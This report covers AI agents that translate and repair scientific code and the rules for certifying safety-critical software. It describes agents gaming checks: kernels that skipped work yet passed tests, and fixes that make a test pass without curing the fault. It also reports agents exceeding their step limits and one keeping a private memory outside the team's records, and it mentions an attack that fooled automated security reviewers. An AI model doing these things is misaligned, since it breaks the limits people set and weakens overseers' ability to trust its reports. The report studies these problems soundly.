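The team had a script to keep raw CUDA code out of the source, but it evidently missed the guard, which tests a Kokkos setting and contains no CUDA code. A reviewer could have found the guard by searching for manufacturers' names, or by measuring how much data moved between memories on each machine. The repaired line still names manufacturers, so a build for Intel GPUs would fall back to the slow route again. A safer condition would test whether the program is running on any GPU.

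### NICAM on two GPUs

Ren and colleagues timed NICAM on two chips that combine a GPU with an ordinary processor, NVIDIA's GH200 and AMD's MI300A. The original Fortran ran only on the GH200, so every speedup is relative to that run:

| | Fortran on GH200 | Kokkos on GH200 | Kokkos on MI300A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for 120 steps | 81 s | 47.3 s | 52.6 s |
| Speedup | | 1.71 | 1.54 |
| Kernel time per step | 441.6 ms | 320.6 ms | 349.1 ms |
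| Kernel speedup | | 1.38 | 1.27 |
| Kernel speedup, adjusted for memory bandwidth | | 1.38 | 0.96 |

The last row matters because AMD's MI300A should have been faster than the GH200. Its memory can deliver 5.3 terabytes a second, compared with the GH200's 4.02. After adjusting for bandwidth, the port's kernels reached only about 70 percent of their GH200 performance on the MI300A, slightly less than the old Fortran achieved on the GH200.

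Ren and colleagues suspect the tile sizes, which they chose for NVIDIA hardware and reused on AMD, but they have not yet tried others. Differences between the two Kokkos backends may also contribute. The usual score, application efficiency, would not reveal the problem, because the port is the only version of NICAM timed on the MI300A and so scores 100 percent there by definition.

Davis found a similar problem in XSBench, a small program based on a nuclear simulation. Its developers had used an automatic tool to convert the CUDA version to HIP. On an MI250X, the converted program took 66 seconds and the Kokkos version took 50. Davis concluded that the converted program probably lacked the tuning that AMD hardware needs.

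Much of the speedup on the GH200 came from removing old, inefficient practices in the Fortran code, such as repeatedly copying fields into temporary arrays and sending the whole pressure field to the CPU to check for instability. A programmer could have removed these from the Fortran too, so the speedup does not show that Kokkos is faster than Fortran. The gains were uneven, and the radiation update became about 10 percent slower.

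Merging neighbouring calculations in the surface and turbulence code produced one of the largest gains. It cut their kernel time from 58.8 to 28.5 milliseconds per step, because the GPU started fewer kernels and stored fewer intermediate results. The merged kernels were harder to review and maintain, but saving about 30 milliseconds out of a total of more than 300 was probably worth the extra work. Timing measurements alone cannot determine whether a saving of 1 millisecond would justify it.

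### Translating and tuning without people

The strongest evidence against the need for an expert comes from Los Alamos. In *From Legacy Fortran to Portable Kokkos*, Gupta, Kamalakkannan and colleagues (2026) built a system of agents that translated Fortran kernels into Kokkos and tuned them with no human intervention during the runs. An earlier version, described in *From Legacy to Portable* (Gupta, Kamalakkannan and colleagues, 2025), handled five kernels for less than $3.50 each in model fees.

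The system works through each kernel in stages:

1. One agent translates the Fortran, and others compile and run the result on the target machine.
2. If something fails, an agent summarises the error and another repairs the code, up to ten times for each kind of failure.
3. A testing agent compares the output with the Fortran's at several problem sizes.
4. An optimising agent reads a profile of the kernel and proposes a faster version, which has to pass the same tests. It gets five rounds.

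The system keeps every correct version, because the last one is often not the fastest.

The researchers tested four language models on six kernels, five times each, for a total of 120 runs on an A100. Five kernels were standard benchmarks, such as matrix multiplication and a Fourier transform. The sixth, called biharmonic, came from a climate model and was split across two files. Each model had 30 runs:

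| Model | Runs with a correct first version | Runs that finished all five tuning rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 24 |
| o4-mini-high | 28 | 17 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 19 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 19 | 8 |

GPT-5's most expensive kernel cost just over $2 on average, and o4-mini-high's cost less than $1. The other two models are free to download, and the researchers ran them on their own computers. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so current models would probably do better.

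The downloadable models were less reliable, but their working code was not always slower. gpt-oss-120b failed all five attempts at a kernel that adds up results across threads, and its Fourier transform on the GPU was slower than the Fortran on an ordinary processor at larger sizes. Qwen, however, wrote the fastest version of three of the six kernels.

The best versions used the hardware well in some cases and poorly in others. The random-number kernel reached 83 percent of the A100's peak arithmetic speed and matrix multiplication reached 35 percent. Two kernels limited by memory reached 77 and 62 percent of what the memory allowed, while the Fourier transform reached only 17 percent. The system also produced working code for an AMD MI250 and an NVIDIA GH200, but in separate single runs, which don't show how reliably it can target other machines.

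Some of the tests were weak. For the random-number kernel, the system checked only that the output was not zero, so a program that produced the wrong numbers could have passed. A few of Qwen's matrix-multiplication programs passed the comparison with the Fortran but reported speeds above the hardware's physical limit, apparently because they skipped part of the calculation. Gupta and colleagues excluded these results, but a program that skipped less work and stayed below the limit would have been harder to notice. They suggest randomly changing the inputs between trials to make such shortcuts harder.

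People also did a good deal of work before the runs. They cut each kernel out of its original program, gave it known inputs and set up the comparison with the Fortran. They added instructions to the prompts after seeing the agents repeat certain mistakes. For biharmonic, they had to change how both programs created their starting data, because the two filled their arrays in different orders and so got different random numbers. The results still suggest that agents can translate and tune an isolated kernel without human direction once it has a good test.

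### From a kernel to an application

The kernels were between 129 and 256 lines long, compared with 74,000 for the ported part of FESOM2. The optimising agent also received profiles of individual kernels. In the first GPU version of FESOM2, such profiles would have covered 7 percent of the step and missed the copying between kernels, which took most of the time.

In an application, many kernels share the same arrays, so a layout that speeds up one can slow down another. Processes exchange halos and wait for each other, and libraries may require data to be in a particular memory. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their kernels do not cover these problems. The biharmonic results hint at the difficulty. GPT-5 produced a correct version in all five runs, but the other three models together did so in only 6 of 15. Tuning then added little speed, and GPT-5's fastest version was often its first.

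Nobody has repeated the FESOM2 or NICAM port without people directing the agents, so it is unclear how much of the speed depended on that direction. People would still have to make some decisions. Finding the unnecessary copies took knowledge of GPUs, but the FESOM2 team also had to understand how oceanographers use the model to know what speed long simulations need, and on which meshes.

Davis proposes combining translation by agents with automatic tuning. After each round of tuning, the team would measure the program's performance on all its target machines and undo the changes if the overall result got worse. Davis describes this for a hypothetical application and has not tested the whole workflow. Timing every round on every machine would have exposed FESOM2's faulty guard early, because the step time on AMD hardware would hardly have changed while the time on NVIDIA hardware fell sixfold.

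## Repairing faults with expert and model together

When a check fails, the simplest way to repair the code is to let a coding agent keep trying until the check passes. A team can also have an expert review everything after the agent finishes. In coupled repair, the expert takes part throughout. The model proposes a diagnosis and one small change, a check measures the change's effect, and the expert judges the diagnosis before the next step.

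The diagnosis matters because a change can make a test pass without fixing the cause of the failure. If a simulated ocean is too warm, an agent could weaken the sunlight until the temperature matches the reference. The real fault, perhaps a missing loss of heat at the surface, would remain. An expert who reviews the code only at the end would have to notice one odd constant among thousands of lines. An expert who reads the explanation "sunlight too strong" when the agent makes the change can ask why it was too strong.

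*Agentic Agile-V* (2026), which recommends a way to organise work with agents, calls bug fixing "causal diagnosis". Before changing the code, the agent should record what the program did and what it should have done, propose hypotheses, list missing evidence and, where possible, write a test that fails because of the bug. It should then apply the smallest patch, rerun the tests, and explain why the fix works and what it leaves unsolved.

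Many developers already step in while a coding agent is working. Respondents to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 people who use these agents, did so when the agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked. A person can often spot these problems by reading a short explanation and a small patch, though a test may miss all of them.

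### Models that repair code alone

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether models can repair code without people. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, September 2026) describes an experiment in which a model was repeatedly asked to fix the same program. The researchers took 40 C++ programs submitted to each of 20 contest problems. Some were correct and some faulty, and they were typically about 40 lines long. In each of up to 100 rounds, the model looked for bugs and edited the program, then received the result as if it were new. It never saw the problem statement, any test results or its earlier edits. The researchers used hidden tests to track whether the program was correct.

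These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at its most predictable setting. A program could change from correct to faulty and back during a run, so both rates exist for each starting point:

| Type of edit | Program at the start | Faulty versions repaired per round | Correct versions broken per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small edit | Correct | 6.2% | 29.3% |
| One small edit | Faulty | 2.3% | 26.1% |
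| Whole file rewritten | Correct | 4.0% | 16.5% |
| Whole file rewritten | Faulty | 10.1% | 7.3% |

The model did more harm than good in every row but the last. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, broke more than 40 percent of correct versions per round when it made small edits.

At these rates, rewriting does the most damage when most of the code is already correct. Suppose 90 of 100 routines are correct and the model rewrites each file once. It would break about 15 of the correct routines (16.5 percent) and repair one of the faulty ones (10.1 percent). The round would help only if fewer than about 38 of the 100 were already correct. This is a rough estimate because the rates are averages over many rounds, but it suggests that asking a model to "look for bugs" is riskiest when a port is nearly finished.

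Many runs ended in cycles, in which the model made an edit, undid it and made it again. In one example, the program calculated the length of part of an address. The model explained that the length should be `l - k + 1`, but changed that expression to `l - k`. In the next round it argued against `l - k + 1`, but put it back. A person reading the explanations would probably have noticed that they contradicted the edits. Some cycles alternated between a correct and an incorrect program.

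*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, April 2026) found that all seven models tested solved more problems when they could repair their own code. Each model wrote short Python functions for two standard sets of problems. If a function failed its tests, the model received the problem, its previous attempt and the error message, and tried again up to four times. The share of problems solved rose by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on the 164 problems of the HumanEval set, and by 16 to 30 points on 257 problems from the MBPP set. The first two repair rounds produced 76 to 95 percent of the gain.

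That result follows partly from the design. The loop stopped as soon as a function passed, so a model could not break a solved problem and the cumulative score could not fall. The size of the gains and a comparison with asking for five independent solutions are more informative. For Llama 3.3 70B, repair solved 93.3 percent of the HumanEval problems, while independent attempts solved 90.9 percent and used about twice as much text. For the smallest model, independent attempts did slightly better.

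Repair rates also depended on the type of error. On HumanEval, the models repaired about 77 percent of errors caused by an undefined name but only about 45 percent of those where the function ran and returned a wrong answer. The cause of a wrong answer is harder to find than an undefined name, which appears in the error message. Most of the faults that worry reviewers of scientific code are wrong answers.

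### A reliable oracle explains most of the difference

Arimbur's models had tests that defined success and determined when to stop, whereas Wang-Lin and colleagues' models had neither tests nor information about what the program was for. The studies also used different models, languages and prompts, so comparing them cannot prove that the tests caused the difference in results.

*Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) comes closer to proving that misleading test results cause models to break correct code. In one experiment, a model had to revise 135 correct programs. It broke 4 of them when it saw test results for the current version and 34, about eight times as many, when the only change was that the results came from an out-of-date version.

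In another experiment with current test results, compulsory revision still broke some correct programs. Although 84.7 percent of programs were correct at some point, 82.0 percent were correct after one revision and 67.3 percent after two. A repair loop should therefore save the first version that passes and stop.

Making a model more cautious is not enough either. *Looping Is Not Reliability* describes a policy that stopped all observed damage to correct programs but repaired fewer faulty ones. When Wang-Lin and colleagues altered Qwen's internal activity to make it less likely to report bugs, it left every correct program intact but repaired none of the faulty ones.

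Often nobody has a test for a new fault, so the agent writes one. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an experiment with 449 repair tasks in which models revised their patches until they passed model-written tests. The patches then faced tests that the models had not seen:

| Model | Patches passing the model-written tests | Of these, patches that also passed the hidden tests |
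|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, before revision | 229 | 179 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after revision | 251 | 187 |
| GPT-4o, before revision | 176 | 118 |
| GPT-4o, after revision | 198 | 127 |

For each model, revision added 22 patches that passed testing, but the number of correct patches rose by only 8 for one model and 9 for the other. The share of passing patches that were wrong rose to 25.5 percent for Claude and 35.9 percent for GPT-4o. Both models are old, but the problem is not limited to weak models. If an agent misdiagnoses a bug, its test can contain the same error as its patch.

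Separating test writing from code repair helps. In *ExecCritic* (2026), one agent writes tests without seeing the repair, and a second agent revises the code but cannot change the tests. Together they solved 72.6 percent of a standard set of real bug reports, 11.4 percentage points more than the original system without tests. The researchers had also trained both agents, so the separation may not account for the whole gain. They warn that the two agents can still misread a bug report in the same way.

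Models can repair faults without a person at each step when automatic checks are strong. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) reports that repair agents fixed every defect the tests detected in two compilers, both written entirely by agents. A compiler suits this approach because its correct behaviour is precisely defined. The same is nearly true of a literal translation of code, but an agent working alone to repair a new formula for ocean mixing is more like Wang-Lin and colleagues' models.

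### Finding where a fault starts

Even a reliable oracle may show only that something is wrong. In a chaotic model, one wrong number soon affects all the others, so it is hard to tell from the final output where the fault began. For the FESOM2 port, Koldunov and colleagues had the agent add small modules to both programs to compare the port with the Fortran in finer and finer detail. With the modules switched off, the Fortran gives exactly the same output as before, so they do not disturb the reference.

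The saved states located one kind of fault that arises from how FESOM2 uses its mesh. FESOM2 stores sea-floor depth at the corners of mesh cells but builds its layers cell by cell, and a translator can easily confuse the two. Koldunov and colleagues do not describe the search in detail, so the following example is an illustration.

Suppose the bottom layer in one cell should run from 2,900 metres down to the cell's depth of 3,000 metres, but the port uses the depth of one corner, 3,040 metres. The layer is then 140 metres thick instead of 100, and the same amount of heat warms it only 71 percent as much. At first the team sees only that temperatures near steep slopes drift away from the Fortran's. The search could go like this:

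1. **Switch off subsystems.** The agent makes a few short runs of both versions, each with something turned off. The difference remains without sea ice and without wind, but disappears when currents no longer carry heat.
2. **Compare saved states.** Both programs record a few quantities at selected points during start-up and after each of the roughly 17 substeps in a time step. The layer thicknesses already differ at the end of start-up, before any current has moved.
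3. **Give both versions identical inputs.** The agent overwrites the port's thicknesses with the Fortran's just before the routine that moves heat. The two outputs now agree, so that routine is sound. Given identical depths, though, the two thickness routines still disagree, so the fault is in the port's thickness routine.
4. **Judge the diagnosis.** The expert reads a few lines and finds a corner's depth where the Fortran uses the cell's. If that is the whole cause, the error should vanish over a flat sea floor, where both depths are the same. One more comparison tests this prediction.

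An agent that stopped after the first step might have changed the heat routine, which was already correct. The switches show which part of the model the fault affects, and the saved states show where it first appears.

Overwriting the inputs is especially useful when a routine follows a calculation that magnifies tiny differences. Without this step, a correct routine can look faulty because its inputs have already diverged.

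In the FESOM2 port, the experts worked less closely with the agent than the definition above describes, because they did not approve each of its steps. According to Koldunov and colleagues, the experts still suggested where to look and recognised errors that the automatic checks "flagged but did not diagnose".

### One hypothesis and one patch

Sadr and colleagues tied each ORB5X repair more closely to a measurement. Whenever ORB5X's output disagreed with the Fortran code's, they gave the agent the quantities that had changed, the size of the errors, the number of processes, the type of processor, the latest patch and the relevant routines. They asked it for one small hypothesis, with either a minimal patch or an extra measurement to test it. They then built the program, ran it alongside the Fortran code where necessary, and compared the output files one dataset at a time.

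The team kept a patch only if it reduced the number of disagreements or the size of the error, or if it left both unchanged and made the next part of the port possible. A developer also reviewed each patch and kept the useful parts. The team prompted the agent to report uncertainty instead of silently filling gaps. Sadr and colleagues found the agent's lists of risks as useful as its code.

A numerical rule like this can reject a correct repair when two faults partly cancel. In an invented example, the right answer is 10.0. One fault adds 0.5 and another subtracts 0.3, so the port gives 10.2:

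| Change | Result | Error | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 0.2 | |
| Repair the first fault | 9.7 | 0.3 | Rejects it |
| Repair the second fault | 10.5 | 0.5 | Rejects it |
| Subtract 0.2 from the result | 10.0 | 0 | Accepts it |

The rule rejects the two correct repairs and accepts a fudge that leaves both faults in place. Someone who understands the diagnosis can override the rule, or compare intermediate results so that each fault appears separately. Sadr and colleagues do not report how many hypotheses were wrong, how many patches they rejected or how long the reviews took, so their account shows that the loop can work, but not how efficient it is.

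Wang-Lin and colleagues found that small edits caused more damage and longer cycles than rewriting the whole file. They suggest that a model can keep the program's logic consistent when it rewrites everything. However, their experiment did not measure the effect of each edit. In ORB5X, small patches make that measurement meaningful, because if ten things change at once, nobody can tell which one helped.

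### Fourteen runs of the same translation

In October 2026, Dhruv and colleagues reported an experiment on how to organise agents between human decisions. In each of fourteen runs, they asked agents to translate files of the particle-physics program MCFM from Fortran to C++, starting with the same 445 candidate files and the same instructions.

People were responsible for the decisions. Domain experts and software engineers wrote a specification that defined a correct translation and a plan that set out the agents' work for each round. Only a person could record an approval. In the folder that held these files, the agents could write only to their own log.

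The agents worked on groups of about five files. They could not start a new group while three finished groups awaited approval, or while any waiting group contained a file that had failed its checks. This limited unreviewed work to about fifteen files, however fast the agents wrote.

The team compared three arrangements. In the first, a multi-agent workflow, several Claude Code agents translated files in parallel and another agent combined and tested the results. The other two used an author–reviewer loop, in which one agent translated and a second checked its work, for up to five cycles. The team ran this loop in its own program, CodeScribe, which enforced limits on the agents, and in Claude Code, where the limits were only instructions in the prompt.

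| Arrangement | Model | Files finished in each run | Cost per file in each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent workflow | Opus 5 | 15 | $2.91 |
| Multi-agent workflow | Sonnet 5, with Opus 5 combining the results | 13, 16 | $2.58, $1.98 |
| Loop with enforced limits | Opus 5 | 15, 14, 12 | $1.05, $0.95, $1.07 |
| Loop with enforced limits | GPT-5.6 Sol | 4, 9, 10 | $1.60, $1.07, $1.01 |
| Loop with enforced limits | Sonnet 5 | 3, 3 | $1.94, $2.09 |
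| Loop with limits in the prompt | Opus 5 | 15, 13 | $1.18, $1.88 |
| Loop with limits in the prompt | Sonnet 5 | 3 | $1.12 |

With Opus 5 throughout, the enforced loop finished about as many files as the multi-agent workflow at roughly a third of the cost per file, but the two arrangements also used different programs to run the agents. In a more controlled comparison, both used Claude Code and Opus 5 and finished the same files. The loop then cost about 40 percent as much per file as the workflow and took about the same time.

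The parallel agents were expensive because each had to read the same background material before translating a small file. Working faster also had little benefit, because the multi-agent runs stopped only when they reached the limit on unapproved work. Dhruv and colleagues say that parallel agents are worthwhile only when both the tasks and the background they require are independent.

The costs are list prices for model use and exclude people's time. Every version of the experiment included human approval, so it does not measure how many errors the approvals prevented.

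### Limits that an agent cannot ignore

CodeScribe checked every command before running it and blocked forbidden ones. It also limited the number of steps an agent could take and protected files that belonged to people. If an agent kept failing, CodeScribe prompted it to report the obstacle instead of continuing. No agent exceeded its limit under CodeScribe, but agents in the Claude Code version often did, including one that took 67 steps when the limit was 30.

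A rejected command also gave the agent feedback. When CodeScribe blocked one agent's attempt to filter a table with a chain of shell commands, the agent read the error message and wrote a line of Python instead. The Claude Code agents were restrained only by a prompt, so they never received that feedback.

Opus 5 cost less per file with enforced limits, about $1.02 against $1.51. CodeScribe also managed the model's stored context more cheaply, so the limits may not explain the whole difference. Sonnet 5 cost more per file in the enforced loop. Its commands failed more often, and each rejection used up a step. Sonnet 5's prices were 40 percent of Opus 5's, but it finished only three files per run in either loop.

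A separate incident shows why people need control over what agents remember. The Claude Code agent that flagged MCFM's precision file for a person also saved a note about it in a private memory outside the shared project. Three later runs relied on the note and skipped the file and the rest of its directory, leaving no trace in the team's records. The original decision was sensible, but a mistaken assumption could have spread the same way.

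A limit on attempts also gives a natural point to call an expert. Linck and colleagues stop their translation system after five failed repairs. After each repair, the system reruns the checks from the beginning and records the failure, the file it edited and the change it made. If the last attempt fails, the person who takes over receives this history and the remaining error. Arimbur's results suggest handing over sooner, since attempts after the second rarely solved much.

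### How much correction parallel code needed

In February 2026, Bantel, Strack and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompts to Performance*, measured how much human help generated parallel programs needed. They asked ChatGPT-5, Gemini 3 and the smaller Qwen3-Coder to solve four problems: estimating π, sorting a list, multiplying matrices and solving a system of equations with the conjugate gradient method. Each model used three programming systems and three kinds of prompt. The researchers then corrected the programs and graded the effort:

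| Grade | Score | Examples of faults |
|---|---|---|
| No fix | 1 | |
| Easy | 0.75 | A missing or outdated header file |
| Medium | 0.5 | A parallel function that captures the wrong variables |
| Hard | 0.25 | Faults that need significant intervention |
| Infeasible | 0 | |

Easy fixes alone were enough to make a substantial share of the failed programs work. Adding medium fixes made every program that Qwen wrote for π and for matrix multiplication work. After hard fixes, nearly all the programs worked except some of Qwen's for the conjugate gradient method, in which threads have to wait for each other at every step. Some of the more severe faults came from threads sharing arrays incorrectly, which caused crashes or silently corrupted data.

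The grades describe the effort of repairing a program already known to be faulty, not the effort of discovering the fault. The researchers had reference outputs for these textbook problems, but a single wrong index in an ocean model might take weeks to find and still count as an easy fix. The grades are also judgements rather than measured hours, and they do not show whether a domain expert would have been faster than a general programmer.

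A program could give the correct result and still run poorly in parallel. In programs that estimate π, Qwen often made all the threads share one random number generator. The answer was right, but up to 128 threads had to compete for the generator, so adding processors sped up the program much less than it should have.

### The comparison nobody has made

No study has compared coupled repair with a single late review using the same amount of expert time. The FESOM2 and ORB5X teams worked closely with their agents and produced working ports, but neither project had a second team that reviewed only at the end. The MCFM runs compared ways of organising agents under the same human rules. The studies of unaided repair involved no experts.

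*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) summarises the nearest evidence, an observational study of 19 developers using the coding agent Cursor. Some developers gave the agent a whole task, while others split the task into smaller ones and worked through them with the agent. The main obstacle was that the agent lacked knowledge the developers had never written down. This favours involving an expert early, but the developers chose their own way of working, and the study did not give both groups equal time.

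Coupled repair could be the worse use of an expert's time. It interrupts the expert for every hypothesis, including those an automatic check would have rejected, and an expert who has approved twenty small steps may look less critically at the whole. People's impressions are not enough to judge whether it saves time. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment in which 16 developers thought Cursor had made them 20 percent faster, but their tasks had taken 19 percent longer. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but the gap between impression and measurement is a reason to record the hours spent on repairs.

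For a fair test, researchers could plant known faults in a translated model and give two groups of experts the same agent, the same checks and ten hours each. One group would judge every diagnosis, and the other would spend all ten hours reviewing the finished repair. The researchers would then count the remaining faults, including any the repairs introduced.

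## Meeting the rules for safety-critical software

Before flight-control software can fly, it has to pass its team's own checks, and its maker has to give an aviation authority evidence that it is safe. Three standards define most of the evidence that makers of safety-critical software collect: DO-178C for aircraft, ISO 26262 for cars, and IEC 61508 for industrial equipment such as the systems that shut down a chemical plant. Regulators and customers accept these standards as the usual way to show that software is safe enough, although they are not laws. DO-178C dates from 2011 and has no separate rules for code from a language model.

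### Levels, requirements and independent checks

Each standard demands more evidence for software that could do more harm:

| | DO-178C (aircraft) | ISO 26262 (cars) | IEC 61508 (industry) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels, from least to most demanding | E, D, C, B, A | A, B, C, D | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| What sets the level | The worst effect of a failure on the aircraft | Severity of injury, exposure to the situation, and the driver's ability to control it | How far the system has to reduce a risk |
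| Where the strictest test coverage, MC/DC, applies | Required at A | Highly recommended at D | Highly recommended at 4 |

The letters run in opposite directions in aircraft and cars, so level A is for the most critical functions in an aircraft and the least critical of the four kinds in a car. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, matches aviation's five levels to failures that are catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor or without effect on safety. A level A program has to meet 71 objectives, 30 of them with an independent check, while a level D program has to meet 26, two of them with an independent check.

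Much of this work is tracing code to requirements. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from car software. A requirement with its own identifier limits engine speed to between 800 and 6,000 revolutions per minute. The function that enforces it has the identifier in a comment, and one line rejects anything below 800 or above 6,000. A reviewer can follow the link from the requirement to that line and on to the tests, which should include the values 799, 800, 6,000 and 6,001.

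The reviewer also follows the links from code back to requirements, to find code that nobody asked for. This is useful with coding agents, which sometimes add unrequested features or "improvements" like those in the failed ocean port. The engine function contains such a line, a check that its inputs exist. The check may be sensible, but the team has to write a requirement for it or remove it.

For the most critical software, someone other than the author has to check much of this work. Tests also have to be based on the requirements, so tests an agent derived from its own code do not count as evidence.

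### MC/DC in four tests

After running the requirement-based tests, the team measures how much of the code the tests exercised. At level C of DO-178C, every statement must have run. Level B also requires every decision to have come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, which requires tests to show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

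Suppose, in an invented example, that a fuel pump should stop if its pressure is low (A) while it is switched on (B), or if there is smoke (C). The program stops the pump when "(A and B) or C" is true. Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Test | A: low pressure | B: switched on | C: smoke | Pump stops? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | False | No |
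| 3 | True | False | False | No |
| 4 | True | False | True | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. In each pair, the outcome changes. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, so one with ten conditions might need 11 tests instead of 1,024.

Tests 1 and 2 alone would satisfy level B. But they would also pass if the programmer had forgotten about smoke and written only "A and B", a mistake that test 4 catches.

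However, all four tests pass if the programmer puts the brackets in the wrong place and writes "A and (B or C)". They even achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code. With this code, the pump keeps running in a smoke-filled compartment as long as its pressure is normal.

A different fourth test would reveal the fault. If A is false and B and C are true, the correct program stops the pump and the faulty one does not. This test forms a pair with test 2, so combining it with tests 1, 2 and 3 also gives a minimal set, and coverage is 100 percent with either set. Someone working from the requirement rather than the formula would probably choose the test that reveals the fault, because the obvious way to test a smoke alarm is to add smoke while everything else is normal.

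### Why a language model is hard to qualify

Checking everything a tool produces can take longer than doing the work by hand, so the standards let a team rely on the output without checking it fully, but only after the tool has been qualified. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains that DO-178C separates development tools from verification tools, and that a companion document, DO-330, covers how to qualify them. Code generators face stricter demands than test tools because they can put an error into the aircraft, whereas a test tool can only miss one. A team that wanted to use generated code at level A without checking it would have to develop the generator to nearly the same standard as the flight software.

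ISO 26262 requires the team to assess what harm an error in the tool could cause and how likely they would be to notice it. If later checks would very probably catch the error, the tool needs no qualification.

*ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program checker of that name, lists what DO-330 requires:

- a document that defines what the tool should do and where its coverage ends
- a plan for verifying the tool
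- a process for reporting and resolving anomalies
- version control that ensures developers use only the qualified version

Conventional code generators can meet these demands. SCADE, a design tool for control software, has a generator qualified for level A work. The generator's input is a formal language, so its makers could test each construct and each rule for combining them. Conventional generators still have bugs. *Bit-Precise Conformance Testing of Simulink Model Checkers* (2026) cites a study that found 11 new bugs in code generation for Simulink, which engineers use to draw control systems as diagrams.

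At a workshop in June 2026, Charrier asked whether an AI tool could be qualified without human involvement (*AI-Based Tooling*, 2026). Charrier works for Wind River, which sells software for safety-critical systems. He objected that a model's results are probabilistic, and that users may not know how it was trained, how often it errs or why it gave an answer. He concluded that a person has to stay involved until the qualification standard changes.

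Randomness is probably the easiest of these obstacles to remove. A team could download a model, keep its weights fixed and set it up to give the same answer to the same prompt. Fixing the version would also help with the rules on changes. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a team can reuse a qualified tool without requalifying it only if, among other conditions, the version, requirements and operating environment are unchanged. A hosted model that its provider updates every few weeks would fail the version condition.

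But a model that gives the same answer every time can still be wrong. The first document on the list is the harder problem, because a request in English, unlike a compiler's input, does not fully define the correct output. A thousand correct functions are evidence of how the model will handle similar requests, but they do not show that the next function will be correct.

Teams can avoid the problem by leaving the model unqualified and verifying its code as if a person had written it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) supports this in principle, writing in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that AI tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification". EASA thinks a tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk if people rely on its output in safety-related work without such verification. With full verification,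 the agent saves time on writing code but not on verifying it, unless its code is easier to check.

### Can a second model be the independent reviewer?

DO-178C defines independent verification as work by a person other than the developer, and allows a tool to do an equivalent job. A second language model would have to count as a tool. If the team relied on its verdict in place of a human review, the model would need qualification, which raises all the problems above. For now, a second model's approval can supplement the required independent review but cannot replace it.

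Zinovyeva and colleagues warn of "correlated blind spots", where the model writing the code and the model checking it belong to the same family and miss the same defect. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model writes 50 faulty functions and a reviewing model normally misses 20 percent of faults. If its misses are unrelated to the first model's mistakes, 10 faulty functions remain. But if 30 of the 50 faults come from a misreading of the requirements that both models share, the reviewer misses all 30, plus 4 of the other 20, so 34 remain.

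Models from different companies may reduce the overlap, but they learn from much of the same public code and text. The reviewer should also see the requirement and the code without the author's explanation. Zinovyeva and colleagues cite research in which the description of a code change systematically swayed automated security reviews. An attacker who could keep rewording the description and trying it on a private copy of the reviewing system got past the system in every case tested.

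Human reviewers can share blind spots and be misled by a confident description too. But the standards also use independence to assign responsibility, which a model cannot take. The FAA makes it a principle to treat AI as an algorithm or computer, never as a human, because calling AI a colleague makes it unclear who is responsible for safety.

### What the authorities have said

Most official documents on AI and safety concern AI inside a product, such as a neural network that helps a pilot find the runway, rather than code written by an AI agent and then compiled by a team. The FAA explains that engineers normally derive each detailed requirement from a broader one, and that this chain breaks for a neural network because nobody can trace thousands of learned weights to requirements. A reviewer can read, trace and test AI-written C code like any other code, so the chain can stay intact and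 the existing rules already apply.

The FAA's roadmap holds companies responsible for their products and for showing compliance "regardless of how those artifacts are created". The agency also planned a policy statement, with a draft due in late 2024, telling applicants to disclose any use of AI in their systems or in preparing their documents. It did not oppose such use. It called research on using language models to write software, test it and trace requirements a high priority, because people also make mistakes in this work, but warned that a model may invent material. In mid-2026, *BWB and AI* (2026), an article by the aviation consultancy JDA Solutions, found no FAA rule or advisory circular on aircraft that companies design with AI. JDA expected the agency to judge the finished design by the existing rules.

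EASA has two larger texts in progress. In November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. These cover systems that learn from data, and Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, reports that EASA will add generative AI later. In June 2026 the agency released a draft of its third AI concept paper, which extends its guidance to advanced automation. Comments are due by 12 August. Both texts are mainly about AI that operates in or around aircraft. Waller's presentation in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists AI-based tools as a separate line of work.

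ELISA, a group that works on Linux in safety-critical systems, lists ISO/PAS 8800, a published specification on AI in road vehicles, in its slides *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026). The slides also list ISO 22440, a draft standard with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. That appendix could eventually give a coding model a route to qualification. According to *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026), bodies such as TÜV and UL, which assess whether products meet safety standards, had no formal criteria for accepting AI-generated evidence.

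Under NASA's 2022 software engineering requirements, projects must already verify automatically generated source code to the same standards as handwritten code, and reach full modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) in safety-critical components. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2025 covers medical devices that contain AI. The American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint advice in 2024 on developing AI systems for nuclear uses, but it is also mainly about AI that performs a function in the plant rather than AI that writes code.

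| Document | Status | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C and DO-330 | In use | All aircraft software and the tools that produce or check it |
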